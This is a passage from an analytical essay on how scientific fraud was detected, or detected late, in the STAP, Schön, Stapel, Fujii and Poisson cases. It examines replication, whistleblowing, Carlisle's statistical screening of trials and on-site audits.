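*Science* rejected an earlier version of the STAP work on 21 August 2012, long before the *Nature* publication. Retraction Watch's *Truly extraordinary, simply not credible, suspiciously sharp* (2014) reproduces the reviews. One reviewer wrote that "this figure has been reconstructed" and identified lanes 3 and 6 as spliced in. RIKEN's committee thought this lane 3 was probably the pasted lane that later appeared in *Nature*. The reviewer also suspected that the supposed new cells were embryonic stem cells that had contaminated the cultures, and that the green glow came from dying cells. The STAP delays therefore depend heavily on whether they are counted from the published papers or from the earlier manuscript.

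| | Schön | STAP, from publication | STAP, from the 2012 manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deceptive act | February 2000 or earlier | 30 January 2014 | August 2012 or earlier |
| First recorded doubt | Autumn 2001 | Within hours | 21 August 2012 |
| Finding of misconduct | 25 September 2002 | 31 March 2014 | 31 March 2014 |
| Time to first suspicion | About 20 months | Hours | Unknown |
| Time from suspicion to action | About 12 months | 2 months | 19 months |

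Schön's time to first suspicion could be as long as three years if he began altering data soon after he arrived. Detection latency was about 27 months from the February 2000 paper, because managers who heard complaints in autumn 2001 did not take these to mean fraud until McEuen showed them the duplicates.

The second stage was longer for STAP than for Schön, counted from the manuscript. The 2012 review was confidential, so *Nature*'s readers and RIKEN didn't have it, and Obokata told the committee that she had not considered it carefully. After publication, people could make the same observation about the same lane in public, and it led to an inquiry within two weeks. *Nature* later maintained that its editors and referees "could not have detected the fatal faults in this work", according to *Scientific American*'s *"Stress-Induced" Stem Cell Findings Are Retracted*. That may be true of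 the contamination, but a reviewer for another journal had spotted the splice by eye. *Nature* also planned to screen more papers for altered images.

The simple STAP protocol also made a difference. An attempt took a week with a dish of mouse cells, whereas rebuilding one of Schön's transistors could take a year. The time an attempt takes seems to matter more than the discipline. An essay in Physics World, written as the Schön case broke, argued that people fake data in biology because they needn't fear a quick and precise repetition, as they would in physics, but in these two cases the biology was tested faster. Laboratories that tried the STAP protocol also reported their results openly, so each could see that others had failed too, while Schön's doubters had shared their evidence in private e-mails and conversations.

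Of the three advantages, public comment on the figures probably contributed most to the quick finding. Failed replications alone had not prompted Bell Labs to investigate, but it formed a committee within weeks of seeing the duplicate figures. RIKEN's inquiry also concentrated on images and text. However, it examined only six items in two papers, while the Bell Labs committee examined 24 allegations involving 25 papers, so public comment doesn't explain all of the difference in speed.

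### What replication can establish

RIKEN found misconduct before it knew whether STAP cells existed. It set up a separate group to find out, and had Obokata attempt the experiment herself under supervision. Grens reported in December 2014 that she had failed (*STAP Author Can't Replicate Results*). In September 2015, *Seven labs worldwide confirm STAP cells cannot be reproduced* (The Japan Times) described 133 failed experiments. Even if the method worked only 5% of the time, the chance of 133 independent attempts all failing would be about 1 in 900. Attempts within one laboratory aren't fully independent, but these failures and Obokata's own are strong evidence that the result was false.

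A failed replication doesn't show why the original result was false. Other laboratories would fail to make STAP cells whether embryonic stem cells had got into Obokata's dishes by accident or somebody had put them there. To investigate this, RIKEN had to examine the original cultures, and in December 2014 its investigators reported that the supposed STAP cells were embryonic stem cells. They found signs of three separate lines, according to Grens, in *Contaminants Could've Accounted for STAP*. They thought that three accidental contaminations were hard to imagine, but could not be certain that anyone had acted intentionally. Science News' *Contamination blamed in STAP stem cell debacle* adds that they could not determine who was responsible.

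A successful replication can mislead as well. Before publication, co-author Teruhiko Wakayama repeated the STAP experiment with a student, after coaching from Obokata. In February 2014 he said, "I know the results are absolutely true". But he could not repeat it after moving to another university, and by March he was calling for retraction. Contamination in the original laboratory could explain his early success, so a repetition with new materials and no coaching is a much better test.

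Beasley and colleagues established that Schön had fabricated results, but they could not directly confirm or refute his physical claims because the data and devices were gone. In November 2002 some physicists still hoped that a few of the effects would prove real. Reich writes that only a couple of the sceptics and would-be replicators in dozens of laboratories became whistleblowers, and that they changed their minds because of the duplicated data.

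## Reports from inside: Diederik Stapel

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, gave invented data to his students and colleagues for at least seven years. Three junior researchers in his department at Tilburg University reported him in late August 2011, and he confessed within days. Failed replications played almost no part in exposing him. The three universities where he had worked each appointed a committee, and the joint final report of the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, *Falende wetenschap* (2012), is the fullest account of the case.

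The committees established fraud in 55 publications and in chapters of ten doctoral dissertations that Stapel supervised. Callaway had reported a provisional figure of about 30 papers for *Nature* in 2011. The first proven case appeared in 2004, when Stapel was a professor in Groningen. Statisticians found signs of fraud in ten more papers, the oldest from 1996, when he was a doctoral student in Amsterdam. His lawyer replied that, as far as Stapel could remember, he had committed no fraud in Amsterdam. The original data for that period no longer exist. The proven fraud therefore lasted seven years, and the deception may have lasted fifteen.

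### How Stapel supplied the data

In Tilburg, Stapel usually began by working closely with a partner, often a graduate student, on a theory and an experiment to test it. The partner prepared the questionnaires and any props, such as chocolate bars. At Stapel's request, the partner often also drew up a table of the results they expected. Everything then went into his car, supposedly for delivery to a school where he had contacts. He told the Levelt Committee that he threw the materials into a dumpster. Then he sat at his computer with a blank questionnaire and made up a data file, which the partner received a few weeks later.

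He also altered real data. Student assistants in Groningen typed in participants' answers and sent the files to Stapel, who changed some of them before the doctoral students saw them. The committees obtained both versions of some files and could compare them. Once, after comments from a journal, he took back a dataset for further analysis and returned it with about ten extra observations, and the data now confirmed every hypothesis. He had learned from peer review what to invent, as Reich argued Schön had.

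### Why co-authors and reviewers missed it

Stapel's co-authors often had the data files but could not trace the numbers to participants. The Levelt Committee's interim report, *Interim-rapportage inzake door prof. dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit* (2011), describes how he prevented them from doing so. When doctoral students asked to run or watch an experiment, he said that the schools would deal only with him and that students should spend their time on analysis and writing. When they asked for the completed questionnaires, he said that the schools had already entered the answers and nobody had room to store the paper. If they persisted, he appealed to trust. He described the schools in enough detail that some people checked features of them online, but these checks couldn't show that an experiment had taken place there.

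Stapel worked with each student separately, so the students assumed that his methods were normal. His colleagues in Tilburg all agreed that doctoral students should collect their own data, but none knew that his students didn't. The dissertation examiners didn't notice either, because candidates conventionally wrote that "we" had collected the data. Senior co-authors received results rather than raw data, which is not unusual in science, according to the interim report.

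Journal reviewers had less to go on, but the published results were strange enough to raise questions. Students in Tilburg surveyed recent issues of two journals in which Stapel often published. On average, the experiments explained 22% of the variance in participants' scores, and four in five explained less than 35%. Some of Stapel's papers reported 85% or even 95%. His datasets also had few or no missing answers, although people who fill in questionnaires by hand almost always skip something. In one article, supposedly independent repetitions of the same condition gave averages that matched to four decimal places.

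Some errors were obvious without any comparison. One article contained a series of results such as *t* = 0.90, *p* < .05. The *t*-value compares the difference between two averages with the random variation in the data. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a *t*-value at least that far from zero more than a third of the time, but "*p* < .05" means it would do so less than one time in 20.

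*The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, an opinion piece in Tilburg's university newspaper, Univers, accuses the committees of hindsight bias because they already knew that most of the research was fraudulent, while the reviewers were judging a star scientist with an unblemished reputation. This is a reasonable defense of reviewers who accepted large effects. About one in five of the ordinary studies in the survey explained at least 35% of the variance, so treating every large effect as suspicious would implicate many honest researchers. But a reviewer could have asked about an impossible *p*-value without suspecting anyone of fraud.

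Common habits in the field also made Stapel's results stand out less. Co-authors told the committees that reviewers and editors sometimes asked them to leave out variables that didn't fit the story, or conditions that had shown no effect. If honest papers omit their failures, a fabricated paper that reports none looks less unusual. Few researchers tried to repeat his experiments, and those who tried and failed tended to blame their own lack of skill, as physicists had with Schön's devices. They also couldn't get the failures published.

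Klaas Sijtsma, a statistician who replaced Stapel as dean, offers a further explanation in *Lessons from the Past and Current Integrity Challenges* (2026). He says that Stapel didn't understand probability well, but that Stapel's colleagues had the same faulty intuitions and so found him hard to catch.

### Doubts that went nowhere

A doctoral student in Groningen once raised doubts about the quality of the data with a close colleague of Stapel's. Nothing followed, because such a serious accusation seemed to require strong evidence and the student had only a suspicion. The Noort Committee couldn't find out enough about the conversation to say whether it should have led to an inquiry.

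In Tilburg, six young researchers raised doubts during Stapel's last year there. They made three reports in 2010 and 2011, and the first two had no result. Two professors were also suspicious of data he had given them, but no action followed in either case.

The committees partly blame the reporting system. Under national guidelines, the confidential adviser for research misconduct should not sit on the university's board, but Tilburg's adviser was the rector, the head of the university. A doctoral student without firm proof was unlikely to go to him. Stapel also had strong support from the board, which had granted him exceptional allowances, and he became dean of his faculty in September 2010. Students could approach a professor instead, but they had to guess how that professor would treat an accusation against a colleague.

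It is unclear whether the early warnings reached anyone with the power to act. One passage of the final report says they went to faculty administrators, and another says they went to members of the academic staff. The interim report concludes that no official ever had evidence compelling enough to require formal action. Even if that is correct, an official who received a vague warning could have asked to see the completed questionnaires.

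### How the students built their case

The best account of the students' investigation is a 2013 *New York Times Magazine* article by Yudhijit Bhattacharjee, quoted at length in Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists*. In spring 2010, a graduate student noticed anomalies in three experiments that Stapel had run for him. When the student asked for the raw data, Stapel said he no longer had them. Later that year, while at the university gym, the student mentioned his concerns to a young professor.

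The professor began attending Stapel's lab meetings and couldn't recall ever hearing of a failed study. He then proposed a joint project, partly to get a closer look at the data. In February 2011 Stapel claimed to have run the experiments. The professor found inconsistencies in the results that confirmed his suspicions, but a senior colleague in the United States told him he needn't feel obliged to report them.

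The student kept investigating with a second graduate student, who spent the spring checking datasets that Stapel had given to students and postdocs over several years. She found many anomalies, including two nearly identical rows in one file. Each row normally holds one participant's answers, so Stapel appeared to have copied and pasted the data.

Copied data are hard to see when a file lists participants by number, but the committees later found that sorting participants by their scores made the copies visible. A match across a whole questionnaire can be strong evidence of copying. If any two people have an even chance of giving the same answer to each of 20 questions, independently of their other answers, a particular pair has about a one in a million chance of matching on all 20. Among 100 participants there are 4,950 pairs, so a complete match would turn up by chance in about one study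 in 200. Real answers are not fully independent, which makes matches more likely than this.

The committees credit three young researchers with making the final report about Stapel. Sijtsma describes them as doctoral students of Marcel Zeelenberg, the head of the social psychology department. He says they wondered why Stapel's students got so much better results, asking, "Are they so smart or are we so dumb?" Having a supervisor other than Stapel probably gave them some protection, although he was still their dean.

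They chose to tell Zeelenberg, but because he was also Stapel's friend, one of them first tested him by describing an invented case of academic fraud as if it were real. He condemned it harshly. They then waited for a conference in London at the end of the summer, so that he couldn't go straight to Stapel's office. They told him after dinner one evening, and by the time he left, at nearly three in the morning, his skepticism had turned to shock.

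### The confession

Zeelenberg confronted Stapel and informed the rector, who also confronted Stapel. Stapel confessed, and according to Sijtsma, all of this happened within one weekend. The university announced the case on 7 September and appointed the Levelt Committee two days later. The committee published its interim findings on 31 October.

The committees' reports don't describe the rector's conversation with Stapel, so it is unclear why Stapel gave in so quickly. The schools were probably the hardest part of his story to defend. In the interim report, the Noort Committee describes schools or participants that didn't exist or that nobody could trace. Stapel could have blamed a copied row on a clerical error, as Schön did with his duplicated graphs, but a school would know whether its pupils had taken part in an experiment.

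Stapel confessed about 16 months after the student's first doubts in spring 2010, but only days after the report to Zeelenberg. Publishers took a median of 38 months to decide the complaints that Shivantha and colleagues sent them. The comparison somewhat favors Tilburg, because the students had spent months gathering evidence and Stapel didn't contest it.

The delay is much longer if it is counted from Stapel's time at Groningen. People there discussed his odd handling of data before he left in 2006. If those discussions count as suspicion, people suspected him within about two years of the first paper proven fraudulent, but no one acted for at least five more years.

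### One person between the claim and the evidence

Only Stapel could connect the numbers in a paper to the people who had supposedly produced them. Colleagues could search his files for copied rows, but someone better at statistics might have faked the data without leaving any. Contacting the schools would have exposed the fraud however realistic the numbers looked, which is presumably why he forbade it.

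The people with the most reason to question Stapel were his students, who needed his data for their papers and his support for their careers. When a master's student found suspicious patterns in some data, he told her that if she wanted a position, she should show she could finish something and just write up the results.

This dependence also hid the fact that experiments tended to succeed when Stapel controlled the data. Some of his doctoral students in Tilburg had collected data themselves, but the committees found that these studies never led to publications because the results were much less interesting than those he supplied. Anyone who had compared the two kinds of study across the whole group would have seen the pattern, but each student saw only a few studies and could attribute the difference to Stapel's skill.

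### What changed in the Netherlands

The interim report recommended two supervisors for every doctoral project in psychology, and an independent confidential adviser. Doctoral students would normally collect their own data, and examiners would check that they had. Researchers would keep their raw data, including completed questionnaires, for at least five years.

In 2012 Stapel's former faculty set up a Science Committee to audit its research. Each year the committee randomly selects about 20 of the faculty's roughly 500 articles and checks how well the researchers stored their data and described their methods. Sijtsma presents this as a way to learn and improve rather than to detect fraud.

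At that rate, a single fabricated article has a 4% chance of being selected. The Levelt Committee found fraud in 34 of Stapel's publications, nearly all from 2007 to 2011, and the chance of selecting at least one of 34 is about 75%. But auditors would detect the fraud only if they asked for the right records. The committee examined 46 articles reporting experiments and obtained data files for 38, but completed questionnaires for only two. An audit that required only a data file could therefore have passed most of his work.

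Honest researchers lose questionnaires too, so missing questionnaires are weak evidence of fraud unless everyone has to keep them. Someone also has to check that they do. Stapel once told a doctoral student from another department to throw out boxes of completed questionnaires, although she said she had to keep them for five years.

Sijtsma judges that the audits work "quite well, but not perfectly" and have made researchers more aware of their responsibilities. But people tend to organize their data only when the committee selects them, some groups do better than others, and researchers who leave become less cooperative. He doesn't report how many frauds the audits have deterred or found, or how quickly they found them, so there is no good evidence yet that audits speed up detection.

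Elsewhere in the Netherlands, university integrity committees still act only after someone complains, and their rulings are advisory, according to Cursor's *How fabricated data and predatory journals pollute science*. Universities also differ in what they disclose. The Stapel committees named every fraudulent paper, but Mare, Leiden University's newspaper, reports that Leiden redacted the titles of 15 fraudulent publications by the psychologist Lorenza Colzato.

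A later case at Radboud University closely resembles Stapel's. In one survey, 233 of 274 participants had values identical to those of another participant, according to Vox's *Article with manipulated data by dismissed psychologist retracted*. Complainants discovered the copying. The researcher did not give the university's committee the raw data, and the committee couldn't find them in the group's shared folders, according to *Former Radboud University scientist manipulated data; the university launches additional investigation*.

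## Statistical warnings: Yoshitaka Fujii and the anesthesia journals

Stapel's students had to gather their evidence in secret, but a leading anesthesia journal published evidence against Yoshitaka Fujii almost 12 years before his employer dismissed him.

The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists' *藤井善隆氏論文に関する調査報告書* (2012), the final report of the society's inquiry, dates Fujii's first fabricated papers to 1993. The investigators judged 171 of 212 research papers fabricated, one fewer than the June 2012 count that Dyer reported. They judged three sound and could not decide on 38. Most of the fabricated papers described randomized trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. The usual subject was nausea and vomiting after surgery, and the usual drug was granisetron.

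### The letter of April 2000

Peter Kranke, Christian Apfel and Norbert Roewer of the University of Würzburg in Germany called Fujii's results "incredibly nice" in a 2000 letter to *Anesthesia & Analgesia*, *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting*. They had noticed that side effects were almost equally common in every group of patients. According to Miller, 13 articles reported exactly the same frequency of headache in all groups, and in eight others the groups differed by no more than one patient.

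In one trial, Fujii reported dividing 270 women into six groups of 45, and exactly three women in each group had a headache. If 18 headaches fell at random among the 270 women, each group would have exactly three about once in 620 trials. Luck could explain one such trial, but not easily a long series of them. Kranke and colleagues put the odds against the whole pattern at 147 million to one. John Carlisle, an English anesthetist who later took up the case, thought they had calculated the wrong probability. His own figure was about 5,600 to one, which was still strong grounds for asking to see the data.

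The journal printed a reply from Fujii beside the letter. He wrote that about 10% of patients on granisetron had headaches, so the groups naturally looked alike. But at a 10% risk, groups of 45 patients would average four or five headaches, with some groups having two and others seven.

Retraction Watch's *Major fraud probe of Japanese anesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii may challenge retraction record* (2012) reports that *Anesthesia & Analgesia* didn't follow up with Fujii's university and went on to publish 11 more of his articles. Steven Shafer, who later became the journal's editor, apologized in 2012 for this "inadequate response". Apfel also wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration, its Japanese counterpart and the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists. He got either no reply or a brief acknowledgment.

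### Private disbelief

Many specialists did believe the warning. Tramèr (2013), in *The Fujii story*, recalls that the editors of most anesthesia journals seemed to have agreed to ignore Fujii and reject his papers. Tramèr edited one of those journals and also sat on an international panel that wrote guidelines on postoperative nausea. When the panel met in 2002, Fujii had published almost 70 trials on the subject as first author. The panel cited none of them and gave no reason. At its next meeting, in 2005, it left out the drug ramosetron because only Fujii had tested it, and nobody asked about either omission.

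This kept his results out of the guidelines, but people outside the circle had no way of knowing that they should avoid them. Fujii moved to journals in surgery, gynecology and other specialties, whose editors had probably never heard of the letter. Almost all his articles before 2000 had appeared in anesthesia journals, compared with about a third after 2005. Systematic reviews continued to include his trials. Two researchers who included them in 2012 argued, among other things, that the journals had not retracted them.

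Kranke and colleagues had tried again in 2001, with an analysis that showed granisetron working much better in Fujii's trials than in anyone else's. The journal published it with an editorial that suggested an innocent explanation. Tramèr also writes that editors and reviewers at several prominent journals had not wanted Kranke to allege fabrication openly. This is hard to check, because he was looking back on his own profession's failings and names no individuals. It would explain why the letter referred only to "an underlying influence".

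The time to first suspicion was therefore about seven years, and the time from suspicion to action was almost 12 years. At least 92 of the 171 papers that the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists judged fabricated date from 2001 or later. A prompt inquiry in 2000 could have prevented about half of the fraud.

### What ended it

In 2011 Fujii submitted a study of dogs to the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia*. Its editor, Miller, wrote to the professor of anesthesiology at Toho University, Fujii's employer, to say that some of the data looked implausible. Nobody had taken that step in 2000. The university found that the study had no ethical approval and that nobody could show the data were real. It set up a committee in September and dismissed Fujii on 29 February 2012, less than eight months after the journal's request, by the society's dating. The formal ground was that he had run eight other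 studies without ethics committee approval, which Toho could establish without proving that he had invented anything.

Carlisle's statistical analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials came out in March 2012, after Fujii's dismissal, although Nautilus' *How the Biggest Fabricator in Science Got Caught* credits statistics with exposing him. The analysis mainly affected the rest of his papers, which Toho had not examined. In April the editors of 23 journals sent it to the Japanese institutions where Fujii had worked and asked them to vouch for 192 papers. The editors would retract any paper for which they had no answer by 30 June.

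This reversed the usual burden of proof, because journals would now retract a paper unless somebody could produce evidence for it. The society's committee announced its findings on 29 June, a day before the deadline. The University of Tsukuba took until 2013 to finish. In the end the institutions vouched for nine papers, and journals retracted the other 183.

Anyone with access to hospital records could easily have found the evidence. At one hospital, Fujii had given anesthesia to five children having surgery for a squint, but his papers described 400. The whole hospital had treated 15 such children in the years the committee checked. He avoided questions from colleagues by not stating where or when he had done a study, so they assumed he had collected the data in a previous job. He also added co-authors without telling them. A former superior was listed on 87 papers published after the two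 men had lost contact.

### How Carlisle's method works

Researchers compare the groups in a trial after treatment to see whether the drug worked. Carlisle looked at characteristics that the treatment could not have affected, such as age and weight. If researchers really assigned patients at random, these characteristics should differ between groups by a predictable amount.

Suppose a trial divides 100 adults at random into two groups of 50, and the standard deviation of their ages (a measure of how widely they vary) is 10 years. The groups' average ages will differ a little by chance. The standard error, which gives the typical size of this difference, is

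10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2 years.

The *p*-value is the chance that random assignment would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the paper. For a difference of 4 years it is about 0.05, for 2 years 0.32, and for 0.2 years 0.92. Over many properly randomized comparisons, *p*-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 8% should lie above 0.92 and about 8% below 0.08.

A value of 0.92 is unremarkable by itself. But suppose the same trial reports equally close matches for height, weight and length of surgery. If the four characteristics were independent, matches this close on all four would occur in about one trial in 25,000 (0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08). People who make up data want their groups to look comparable and tend to make them too similar. Values crowded near zero are also suspicious, because the groups then differ more than random assignment would normally produce.

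Carlisle measured how widely the group averages scattered in Fujii's trials, many of which had more than two groups. On a scale where chance gives a scatter of 1, average weight in 438 groups of patients had a scatter of 0.55. He calculated that the probability of this happening by chance was less than 1 in 10³³. None of the 13 continuous measurements he tested in Fujii's human trials fit what chance would produce. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists reprinted his analysis with its report.

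The method is much weaker when applied to one trial. Carlisle analyzed a granisetron study with five groups of 20 patients, and at first the groups looked too similar (*p* = 0.0017). After he allowed for rounding and skewed data, the value rose to 0.06, and he concluded that the trial was not unusual. The committee later judged 125 of Fujii's 126 double-blind randomized trials to be fabricated, so the granisetron trial was very probably fabricated too.

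When tested individually, 97 of Fujii's 135 human trials looked abnormal, compared with 12 of 139 by other authors. Suppose an editor applied the test to 1,000 trials, of which 50 were fabricated as crudely as Fujii's. At those rates, the test would flag about 36 of the fabricated trials and 82 of the others, so fewer than a third of the flagged trials would be fabricated. An editor could reasonably ask all 118 teams for their data, but it would be wrong to accuse them of fraud.

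### Objections to the method

Fujii objected that his patients were alike. He had excluded older and obese people, and he wrote that most Japanese people were "middle-sized". But the test accounts for this, because similar patients have a smaller standard deviation. If the standard deviation of ages in the example were 5 years instead of 10, the groups' average ages would typically differ by about 1 year instead of 2. Carlisle and two editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* answered that the mathematics holds for any population, and asked for the original data. Fujii told the society's committee that he had kept no raw data, only some spreadsheets.

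A better objection is that characteristics are often related. Tall people tend to be heavier, so a trial whose groups happen to match on height is more likely to match on weight. If height and weight carried exactly the same information, the four close matches in the example would count as three, and the probability would rise from one in 25,000 to about one in 2,000. This can't explain the results for Fujii's trials as a whole, because Carlisle tested weight separately, across trials that supposedly had different patients. It matters when an editor combines several characteristics to judge one trial. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports that 25 of 526 submitted trials had a combined *p*-value below 0.01, when about five should have. Carlisle found false data in 12 of the 25. The other 13 are still more than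 twice the expected number, and related characteristics may account for some of them.

Rounding can also make groups look too similar. If a paper gives ages in whole years, averages of 46.6 and 47.4 both appear as 47. In the example, two rounded averages would match about 20% of the time, so four matches would occur in roughly one trial in 700. Someone who took the printed numbers as exact would think this almost impossible. Carlisle's later method handles rounding by simulating unrounded values that would round to the printed ones, then choosing the least suspicious result.

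Authors also make honest mistakes. The most common is probably confusing the standard deviation with the standard error of a group's average, which is about seven times smaller in a group of 50. If a paper labels the standard error as the standard deviation, ordinary differences look very large. Carlisle therefore swapped the two to see whether the anomaly went away.

No statistical check of this kind can show intent. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that Carlisle later screened 5,087 published trials from eight journals and found extreme *p*-values in more than 80. One of the trials he flagged was an influential study of the Mediterranean diet. According to ANZCA's *Catching the fraudsters in medical research* (2019), the *New England Journal of Medicine* checked his work independently, and the study's authors retracted and republished it. Carlisle says this was the only one of his earlier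 discoveries not caused by deceit.

### Asking for the patients' data

Carlisle can test about ten averages in a typical trial report. The spreadsheet behind the report, with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement, may hold thousands of numbers. A fabricator who carefully balanced the averages may still have filled the rows by copying and pasting.

Carlisle studied all 526 trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. He obtained spreadsheets for 153 and judged that 67 of them (44%) contained false data. Among the 373 trials without spreadsheets, he found false data in six (2%). He called a trial a "zombie" if the false data were bad enough to make it worthless. There were 40 zombies (26%) among the trials with spreadsheets and three (1%) among the others.

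Spreadsheets explain only part of the roughly 20-fold difference in detection, because Carlisle didn't choose the 153 trials at random. At first he asked for data only when something already looked wrong, such as copied text or an author with a bad record, so those trials would have contained more false data than the others anyway. From early 2019 the journal asked for spreadsheets with every trial from seven countries: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Carlisle writes that these countries submitted the most manuscripts, but France and Germany each sent more trials than Iran and Turkey combined. Ioannidis (2020), in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, calls the seven "suspect" countries.

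Comparing all submissions before and after the policy changed avoids part of this problem, because it includes the trials that nobody suspected.

| | Before March 2019 | After March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials submitted | 314 | 212 |
| Trials with spreadsheets | 16 (5%) | 137 (65%) |
| Trials judged to contain false data | 12 (4%) | 61 (29%) |
| False data among trials with spreadsheets | 8 of 16 (50%) | 59 of 137 (43%) |
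| False data among trials without | 4 of 298 (1%) | 2 of 75 (3%) |

The share of trials with spreadsheets rose by about 60 percentage points, and the share judged false rose by 25 points. If nothing else had changed, every 100 extra spreadsheets would have exposed about 42 trials that would otherwise have passed. That suggests the spreadsheets made a large difference, at least for trials from the seven countries. Requests based mostly on suspicion did only slightly better than requests based on country, although 16 trials are too few to conclude much from.

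Other things may have changed, though. Carlisle was gaining practice and may have been expecting to find more fraud. He knew which trials came with spreadsheets, and Ioannidis points out that no second person classified the trials to see whether they would agree with him. A journal could get a clearer answer by requesting spreadsheets for a random half of its submissions and having someone else judge the anomalies.

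The study also showed that the earlier method catches few trials with false data. Of the 73 trials that Carlisle judged to contain false data, 61 had a *p*-value above 0.01 for their starting characteristics. An editor who asked for data only when the value fell below 0.01, the threshold the *New England Journal of Medicine* had used, would have missed 84% of the 73.

Spreadsheets don't always reveal fabrication either. Carlisle spent hours editing one trial and noticed repeated runs of numbers only in its fourth revision. The authors then said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. In another trial, which had 536 patients and which *Anaesthesia* had already published, he found copied blocks after sorting the rows by age, height and weight, much as sorting had revealed Stapel's copies. Ioannidis thinks Carlisle caught only the careless fabricators, and that more skillful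 ones would still get through.

### What journals have done since

In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, a further study of trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*, Bramley (2024) found that identifying a problematic trial often depended on having the individual patients' data, which supports the case for spreadsheets. The problematic trials all came from single hospitals or centers and tended to have fewer authors, but otherwise Bramley couldn't reliably tell them apart from the rest. A journal that asks for patient data only when a paper looks wrong would therefore probably miss some of them.

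A few journals, including the *British Medical Journal* and *PLoS Medicine*, had made sharing trial data standard by 2020. Sharing lets readers check the numbers after publication, but someone still has to do the checking. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent about three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet. At that rate, all 526 submissions would take nearly 1,600 hours, or about ten hours a week over the three years. A large journal could pay for this, although a less practiced editor would need longer.

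Systematic reviewers have to depend on trials published years ago, for which the data are often unavailable. Carlisle himself co-wrote a 2006 review of drugs for postoperative nausea that cited 69 of Fujii's papers. In *Can we trust the data?* (Carlisle, 2024), he recalls including 737 trials in the review and notes that it has since been retracted. Screening published trials can still be useful when guidelines depend on them. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* describes a group of papers by Mario Schietroma and colleagues that had informed World Health Organization advice on giving oxygen during surgery. After the papers were screened with Carlisle's method, journals retracted them and the organization revised its advice.

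Rejected trials can reappear in other journals, as Miyakawa's rejected manuscripts did. At least 24 of the trials in which Carlisle found false data were later published, including 15 zombies. Three appeared in *Anaesthesia* itself, two of them after the authors had corrected what the editors took for honest errors. Fabricators can also learn from a rejection what to fix. Shafer told Nautilus that he once rejected a paper on breathing tubes after Carlisle's test suggested fraud, and the authors sent it to another journal with new numbers. He and that journal's editor wrote to the head of the authors' department, who replied that the authors would not be doing any more research.

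Most editors have had less success with institutions. Carlisle reports that *Anaesthesia* had "great difficulty" getting universities and other employers to investigate suspicious trials, even when the authors could not explain them. One institution had not finished its investigation more than a year after the journal asked for it. Bolland and colleagues began sending journals statistical evidence against 33 trials by another Japanese group in March 2013, and the first retractions came in October 2015.

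Journals were slow to retract papers even by Yuhji Saitoh, a frequent co-author of Fujii's. In 2016 Carlisle and John Loadsman published an analysis of dozens of Saitoh's papers, which helped prompt an inquiry by the same Japanese society. The following year the society asked journals to retract nine papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Society recommends 9 retractions* (2017). Retraction Watch's *A year ago an academic society recommended nine papers be retracted* (2018) reports that journals had retracted two of them a year later.

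## On-site audits: Roger Poisson and the breast cancer trials

Checking a spreadsheet can reveal copied rows, but the author still supplies the data. Large cancer trials also send auditors to hospitals to compare the submitted forms with patients' medical charts. Roger Poisson, a breast cancer surgeon at St. Luc Hospital in Montreal, falsified records under such a system for 13 years.

Poisson enrolled patients for the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), a network of about 500 institutions that the surgeon Bernard Fisher ran from Pittsburgh. The US National Cancer Institute paid for most of its research. The NSABP's best-known trial found that women with early breast cancer did as well after lumpectomy, which removes only the tumor and some surrounding tissue, as after removal of the whole breast.

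In a 1994 newspaper series that The Cancer Letter reprinted, Poisson recalled first changing a date in 1977, for a woman who had missed a trial's deadline of 30 days after diagnosis by a few days. Federal investigators eventually found 115 false entries affecting 99 of his 1,511 patients, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Accused Of Forsaking Its Mission In House Hearings On Screening Statement* (1994). Nearly all the entries made an ineligible patient look eligible. Poisson believed that patients got better treatment in trials, and he compared changing the dates to "crossing against a red light at 2 o'clock in the morning". His data managers knew and admitted making false entries at his request, but the first warning came from Pittsburgh.

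### Two dates for one operation

In June 1990 Teresa Wright, an assistant at the Pittsburgh office, found two copies of the same medical report from St. Luc. They gave different dates for the patient's surgery, 19 June and 29 June 1987, and only one of those dates made her eligible. Walter Cronin, the network's deputy director, wondered at first whether a French-speaking hospital kept its records differently.

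The network's routine audits, which covered eight charts at every center regardless of enrollment, had missed the falsification. About 6.6% of Poisson's patients had false data, so a random sample of eight charts would include about 0.5 falsified cases on average. The later audits were much larger.

| Audit of St. Luc | Charts | Falsified cases expected in a random sample | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|
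| Routine visits | 8 each | 0.5 | Missed the falsification |
| September 1990 | 20 | 1.3 | 13 consent forms signed too late, and other discrepancies |
| January 1991 | 120 | 8 | 5 altered cases and two sets of records |
| Four visits in 1991 | 1,511 | 99 | 99 patients with false data |

A random sample of eight would have had about a 42% chance of including at least one falsified case, and less in the early years, when Poisson altered few records. Fisher said that finding those would have been "like looking for a needle in a haystack". Even an auditor who picked a falsified chart could have missed the change if the chart contained only the altered surgical report, because it would match the form that St. Luc had sent to Pittsburgh. To catch the change, the auditor would have needed a record that Poisson's office didn't control, such as the operating room's schedule.

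The network's auditors also photocopied records and took them back to Pittsburgh, a National Cancer Institute official told Congress (*NCI Apologizes For Mismanagement Of NSABP, Says Fisher Resisted Criticism*, The Cancer Letter, 1994). After the scandal, the network proposed that patients sign a form confirming the dates that made them eligible. This would be a better check, because a surgeon who wanted to change a date would need the patient's help.

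On 7 December 1990, Fisher and his chief statistician told Poisson about the problems and warned him that a more intensive visit would follow. *Investigating possible fraudulent activity at a research site* (Knott, Henderson and colleagues, 2015) recommends that auditors instead visit promptly, without revealing their concerns, and interview staff one at a time. Poisson had about a month to clean up his files, but evidently didn't. On the third day of the January visit, Cronin found two versions of a laboratory report, one labeled "vrai" (true) and the other "faux" (false).

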